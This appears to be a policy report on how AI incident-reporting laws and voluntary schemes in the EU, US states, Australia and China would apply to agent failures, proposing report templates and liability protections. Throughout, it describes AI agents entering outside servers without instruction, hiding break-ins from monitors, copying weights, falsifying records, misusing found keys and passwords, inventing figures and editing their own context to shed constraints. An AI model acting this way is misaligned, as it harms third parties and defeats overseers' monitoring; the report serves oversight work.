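The Force met again on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but the administration's account did not say what would trigger a report or give any deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the signatories of the White House accord and agreed dates for audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no date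 for an incident-reporting system. After two months, the administration had made a firm demand and assigned someone to build a process, but had not published a binding rule.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to create a federal reporting duty. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and would cover many events that California's law does not. CNA reported in September that the bill's sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions against harm.

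Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

On 19 November, Trahan proposed that federal law instead set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. That would require deciding what counts as "more protective". For example, New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but a federal law with a 15-day deadline and a broader definition of an incident could be more protective than either.

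The main obstacle to a federal law is now the president. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract such a supermajority, though he is less sure of this than of support for measures against the theft of American models. Like the whistleblower bill, these bills lapse in January if they haven't passed.

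State laws remain in force. The administration has tried to weaken them with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, but Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these is a statute. In March the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, so under its approach any mandatory reports would presumably go to an existing agency.

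Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow that document instead. A developer that made this choice and then failed to follow the document would violate California law, even if the document was voluntary at the federal level. The October practices seem unlikely to qualify, because they set no fixed deadline for voluntary reports.

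California may also extend its own rules. On 18 November the state published recommendations for safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). These proposals for legislation don't change what a company must report today.

### Australia and China

Australia's existing reporting duties fall mainly on the organisations that suffer a breach. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents within 12 or 72 hours, depending on the impact. Neither rule clearly requires a foreign AI developer to report that its agent broke into an Australian system. OpenAI may therefore not have missed any Australian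 legal deadline when it delayed telling Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

Australia's November 2026 review does not by itself change what companies must report. A recommendation the government accepts is a statement of policy, and it binds companies only when parliament passes a law or a regulator makes a rule under its existing powers. Until then, an AI company that agrees to notify the government sooner is doing so voluntarily.

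China regulates AI services and network security separately. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover most failures during testing.

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, have much shorter deadlines. For sufficiently serious incidents, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other network operators have four. These deadlines suit an outage or an intrusion that staff notice while it is happening. The duty to report depends on harm to the operator's own network or data. If a developer's AI agent attacked somebody else, the developer's duty would therefore depend on whether its own systems had also suffered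 an incident, while the victim would more clearly have to report.

### One break-in under every regime

Suppose a large American AI company is testing an agent, and the agent enters a manufacturer's server without being told to. It opens some product manuals but reads no personal data, damages nothing and injures nobody. Staff stop it within an hour. The company is listed on a US stock exchange and has signed the EU Code.

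| Regime | Must the AI company report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | None of the listed harms occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, within 5 days | The break-in may be a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | The test agent isn't a high-risk system |
| California SB 53 | No | No injury, catastrophe or deception of the developer |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Same definition as California |
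| Illinois SB 315 | Depends | The act's own definition decides |
| US securities rules | Probably not | The company's own systems weren't at risk |
| State breach laws | No | The agent read no personal data |
| Consumer protection law | No | There is no general duty to notify the FTC |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, according to the Force | No statute or penalty identified |
| October 2026 US practices | Voluntary | A control incident, if the action was significant |
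| Australian law | Probably not | The main duties fall on the victim |
| Chinese law | Probably not | No public service, and no harm to the company's own network |

The EU Code is the hardest to apply. A lawyer could argue that opening a few manuals isn't serious, or that the Code doesn't cover a research model the company never intends to sell in Europe. The company would lose little by sending a short report anyway, and the AI Office could then ask about other agents with the same access.

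The answer changes quickly if one fact does. In each row below, everything else about the break-in stays the same.

| Changed fact | What becomes reportable |
|---|---|
| The agent reads customers' personal records | The manufacturer may have to notify customers and regulators; the AI company needs to tell the manufacturer |
| The agent causes a machine to bruise a worker | California, within 15 days, if this counts as loss of control; probably not an EU serious incident |
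| A worker dies | California, within 15 days; the EU, within 10 days under the Code |
| The server runs a power grid, and the agent causes serious, irreversible disruption | The EU, within 2 days under the Code; California only if people are hurt or the catastrophic threshold is met |
| The agent copies its model's weights to the server | The EU, within 5 days under the Code; not California on that fact alone |
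| The agent hides the break-in from the company's monitors | California, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| It does so in a test designed to elicit deception | Not California, under the deception trigger |
| The agent also damages the company's own systems, and investors would consider this material | US securities disclosure, within four business days of that decision |

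The European and Californian definitions differ widely. California would require companies to report a minor injury but not a model that had copied itself to an outside server, which most safety researchers would consider far more alarming. A simple improvement would be to require companies to report any unauthorised copy of a frontier model's weights, whether or not it has hurt anyone. States could also require a short confidential report whenever an agent enters an outside system without being instructed to. The definition of a control incident in the October practices would be a reasonable starting point, provided legislators defined "significant".

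If an attacker's hidden instructions had sent the agent to the server, the event would probably no longer be a control incident. Any duty to report it in Europe or under the data breach laws would remain, because those duties depend mostly on the harm. The duty in California could change, because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control and a company might argue that it hadn't lost control of the model in the sense the law means.

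Even a broad duty to report would do little about incidents that nobody has noticed. Deadlines in California, New York and the EU Code start when the company discovers an incident, determines that one has occurred or becomes aware of one. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its model sent to Philadelphia police, and under rules like these it would not have missed a deadline in that time. A reporting law therefore needs a separate duty to monitor agents, because otherwise a company that doesn't look for incidents can easily comply.

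### Filings and enforcement so far

The Hugging Face break-in has produced the most legal activity. According to The Next Web in September, California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it, and 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. The attorney general can investigate under general consumer protection or hacking law, so an investigation doesn't mean that the state considers the break-in a critical safety incident.

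The argument that this was a critical safety incident under SB 53 rests on deception by OpenAI's agents, which tried to falsify records during a test that measured hacking skills and was not designed to elicit deception. California would still have to show that the agents did this to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small experiments that never reached its monitors' logs. A court decision on this would help every developer, because the deception trigger is the only part of SB 53 likely to cover most of the serious agent incidents seen so far.

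There is no public record of a fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. New York's law has not yet taken effect. The European Commission has not said whether the report it received about the German wiki was legally required.

Because California's reports are confidential, a lack of published cases doesn't show that companies have filed none. The annual summary due from January 2027 may give the first official count. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymised description could identify the company, so officials may publish little more than a number.

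## How an external reporting system could work

Existing laws would have required few reports about the incidents of 2026, so companies mostly chose what to disclose and when. Under an external reporting system, an outside body could ask every company for the same facts, compare the answers, and warn companies about weaknesses they might have in common. Such systems have operated in aviation and cybersecurity for years, with mixed results.

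### What a report should contain

The European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have each proposed what an AI incident report should contain. CSET's version covers the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Sidhu and colleagues compared the three proposals and drew up their own template in July 2026. All three proposals include timing and harm, but they call for different details.

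| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Product identifiers and software versions | How people were using the system, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards that describe a model's uses and limits |
| Harm | Mainly harm to users | Harm to a wider range of groups, such as children or businesses | Also how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |
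| Cause | A likely cause first, the root cause in the final report | Categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance | Detailed categories from the start |

These differences reflect different ideas of what a report is for. An official deciding which incidents to investigate needs only a page or so, while a researcher looking for patterns needs the same details about every case. The template asks for a short initial report and lets companies add the rest in follow-ups under the same reference number. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They also keep the description of what the system did separate from the explanation of why, which helps prevent an early guess about the cause from becoming the official account.

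The template works best for products already on the market. If an agent escaped from a test without hurting anyone, the company would have to choose "other" for both the intended use and the type of harm. The field for safeguards is optional, although other companies can probably learn most from which safeguards failed. The timeline doesn't include the date on which the company told the people affected, so it would not have shown OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal. The template also requires the reporter's name, which would deter an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

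### An invented incident, reported twice

Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model on office work in March 2027. Staff give an agent a copy of a university library's catalogue and ask it to remove duplicate entries, using only that copy. The copy is incomplete, and the agent instead edits the live catalogue using a password it finds in a public code file. The company notifies the authority the next day and sends a final report six weeks later.

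| Field | Early notice, 3 March | Final report, 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent logged in to a library's server and changed records, against its instructions | Two agents logged in; one changed records for 41 minutes, the other changed nothing |
| System and version | Unreleased model, test version 3, with web access | Same version; the company has kept its weights |
| Harm | About 300 records changed (estimated); access to personal data unknown | 312 records changed, all since restored; the library's logs show no access to borrowers' data |
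| Timeline | Began 2 March (estimated); company detected it at 09:40 on 3 March and told the library at 11:05; end unknown | Began at 22:14 on 2 March; staff stopped the agents at 09:52 on 3 March; library restored the catalogue on 5 March |
| Safeguards in place | List of approved websites; monitoring of agents' actions | The list wrongly included the library's site; the monitor reviewed overnight runs only in the morning |
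| Causes | Unknown; possibly a leaked password | Incomplete copy, leaked password, wrong list, late monitoring; in 200 replays, 6 agents used a password they had found |
| Remedies | Agent stopped; library advised to change the password | Agents can now report missing data; monitor reviews all runs within minutes; no agent used a found password in 300 new replays |
| Remaining risk | Unknown | Probably fewer than 1 run in 100; the head of research has accepted this |

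The early notice doesn't mention the second agent and gives no firm cause, but an official could already ask whether other agents had the same access. If the authority fined companies for such gaps, they would wait to report until they were sure of the facts.

The final report is most useful to other companies. A competitor would not need to know anything about the design of the reporting company's model to check whether its own agents use passwords they find and whether its own monitors wait until morning. The replay figures also make it harder for the reporting company to overstate its success.

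### What to report and who should receive it

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favour a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A legal duty to report reduces the disadvantage that candid companies such as Anthropic face when their competitors stay silent. But it also encourages lawyers to report only what fits the legal definition of an incident, so voluntary reports would still be needed for unusual events that its drafters did not foresee.

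The stages a reporting system covers matter as much. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legally mandated system and puts frontier AI development in the same class as civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. But the proposed system covers incidents after deployment, so it would have missed most of the agent incidents of 2026, which happened during training and testing.

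It is harder to decide whether companies should report near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that could have caused harm in its definition of an incident. Hoefer cites similar advice from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, which wants reporting systems to cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports. But reporting every near miss could create too much work, especially if officials have to read each report. A company could instead report minor near misses as totals and describe only the new or serious ones. If its filters blocked 4,000 attempts by agents to reach forbidden sites in a month, it might report that total and describe the two attempts that got past the first filter.

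Companies would also need a rule for counting repeated events, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Companies could file one report per underlying failure and state how many agents, runs and victims it involved. This would prevent them from filing 700 reports about one attack or combining 700 separate failures into a single vague report.

A company may already have to deal with authorities in Brussels, California and Washington over a single incident. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that existing regulators would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier AI if reports were split among them. It wanted the UK's technology department to collect the reports. A single office could accept one form and forward it to the authorities that need it, but it would also hold records of unfixed weaknesses that thieves and foreign governments would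 want to steal. It should therefore store the most sensitive technical details separately, or leave them with the company for inspectors to read on site.

Early notices should be confidential because they contain guesses and may describe unfixed security holes. Once the developer has fixed the problem, there is much less reason to keep the whole report secret. The authority could publish a summary with the developer's name, the type of failure, the harm and the fix. It could leave out any details that would help someone repeat the attack, and the victim's name if the victim asked.

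Analysts can use the reports to reconstruct one incident in detail or to look for the same cause in many. For single incidents, Sidhu and colleagues describe a method that separates factors in the system (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as the tools it could reach) and errors (such as misreading a request). Finding causes shared across incidents requires comparable records, so the template's answers should be machine-readable.

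The findings then have to reach people who can act on them. In the 2026 incidents at the testing contractor Irregular, several developers' models reached real systems. If Irregular's other customers had been warned as soon as one developer found the problem, they might have checked their own tests. The reporting office could send such a warning within a day, without naming the first developer, and ask each recipient to confirm that it had checked.

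### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

Partly because of that crash, the US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent it more than two million reports. NASA removes their names, alerts the people who can fix urgent hazards, and adds reports to a public database. Pilots trust NASA partly because it has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.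 This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts.

The number of reports shows that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Voluntary reports also can't show how often a hazard occurs, since nobody knows how many people notice it without reporting it.

Aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy in AI. One pilot among many thousands is easy to hide, but readers could often identify one of the few frontier AI companies from the technical details in a report. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so a repair for one usually works for all, while two companies' models may need different repairs for similar behaviour. A detailed public account of how an agent avoided its monitors could also help attackers, or end up in the training data of later models.

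The aviation system mainly takes reports from individuals, so the closest equivalent would be a channel for AI companies' employees. An engineer who had wrongly dismissed an alert could report the mistake to a neutral office without her employer's permission. She would need protection from both the regulator and her employer, which could use her report as a reason to fire her.

US cybersecurity law provides a model for reports by organisations. Under a 2022 act, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once CISA's rules take effect. In its 2024 draft of those rules, CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033. The act stops agencies from basing enforcement action on information obtained only from a report, though they can still act on evidence from elsewhere.

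Voluntary sharing has been less reliable. A 2015 law protected companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of cyber threats, such as addresses that attackers use. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that, despite this protection, the number of these signs shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped. A reporting system for frontier AI would have even fewer contributors, so one withdrawal could remove much of its information.

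Cybersecurity also has a common catalogue of software flaws that gives each flaw a number everyone can use. OpenAI excludes model behaviour, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, from its policy on assigning these numbers and refers people to other channels. Two companies could therefore describe the same tendency in their agents in different words and not realise they had the same problem.

The largest difference is that the organisation reporting a cyber incident is usually its victim, whereas in a control incident the company's own agent caused the incident. Protecting a company whose agent broke into a hospital's systems is much harder to justify than protecting a hospital that reports a break-in.

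### Whether a report should protect the company

In November 2026, the US government appears to have moved towards protecting AI companies that report incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the news page of the software company Emergent, relies on an unnamed official. According to the post, the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials thought existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

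The post gives the meeting's date as 14 November but also says it took place on a Thursday, which matches the Force's meeting two days earlier. The Force does not appear to have published the advice, so its exact scope is unclear.

This would be a marked change from October, when Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Advice to federal agencies doesn't stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing, so even a company that trusted the new policy might hesitate to put everything in writing.

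The argument for protecting companies from penalties when they report an incident is that they can often keep it secret instead. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. Suppose an agent leaves almost no trace on another firm's server, and its developer thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will find out. If the fine is $10 million either way, reporting costs $10 million and silence costs $500,000 on average. For punishment alone to make silence more expensive than reporting, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $200 million, but California's maximum is $1 million.

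The argument against exempting companies from penalties for incidents they report is that they would have less reason to prevent those incidents. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argue that people injured by AI products need to be able to hold the companies to account, as they can in other industries. This may already be difficult. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports legal experts' warnings that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. A broad exemption from regulatory penalties would weaken one of the remaining incentives to be careful.

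There is a strong case for giving companies that report incidents some protection, but it should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. Agencies could promise not to use an early notice as evidence for a fine but still investigate independently. Victims should keep their right to compensation. A company should lose its protection if it failed to warn the victim, destroyed evidence, or let the same thing happen again without trying to fix it. Aviation's reporting system has similar limits, since a pilot's report doesn't excuse an accident or a deliberate violation.

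This narrower protection wouldn't make every company candid, because one that expected to pay a lot in compensation could still gain by staying silent. Inspections could weaken that incentive. If auditors with access to the company's records raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 50%, the fine for concealment in the earlier example would need to exceed only $20 million. In October, the Force was considering independent checks of this kind. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Kupor as saying, "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work.

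### What exists so far

OpenAI's voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, from September 2026, is a partial substitute for outside reporting. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether the company should publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, including those that may require notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have fallen into this last group. OpenAI has therefore set no deadline for the cases in which outsiders are most likely to need a warning.

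The first six reports contain useful information. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an incident in which a user asked a model for earnings figures. The model searched for exposed keys to other services, used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still couldn't get them. In another case, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such edits. The company warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. To judge that, readers would need to know how many runs OpenAI searched and how likely its search was to find a case.

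The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six cases to October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. For now, each company decides whether to tell the public when its own models misbehave.

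Companies can use the Frontier Model Forum to tell competitors about a failure without making it public. The Forum has set up legal arrangements to protect members' trade secrets and comply with competition law. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum hopes to admit other frontier AI companies and share some information with governments, but so far only its six members have taken part.

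The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) said that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum has since explained the rules but has not published how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. It could publish both figures without revealing any weakness.

Victims and researchers can report to public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, without a company's cooperation. These databases are useful for recording harm that people can see, but an engineer can't use them to report an unfixed flaw in confidence, and their editors can't make a company hand over its logs. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but has applied none of them to all its records, so totals by type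 of incident are unreliable.

The United States and China also have the beginnings of a government-to-government channel for AI incidents, which the US government announced in late September 2026 after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Axios. Its main use would probably be to prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake it for a US government attack. A quick message naming the developer and confirming that the agent had stopped could prevent retaliation, if Chinese officials believed it. The US government could send that message only if the company reported the incident within hours, which no federal rule clearly requires.
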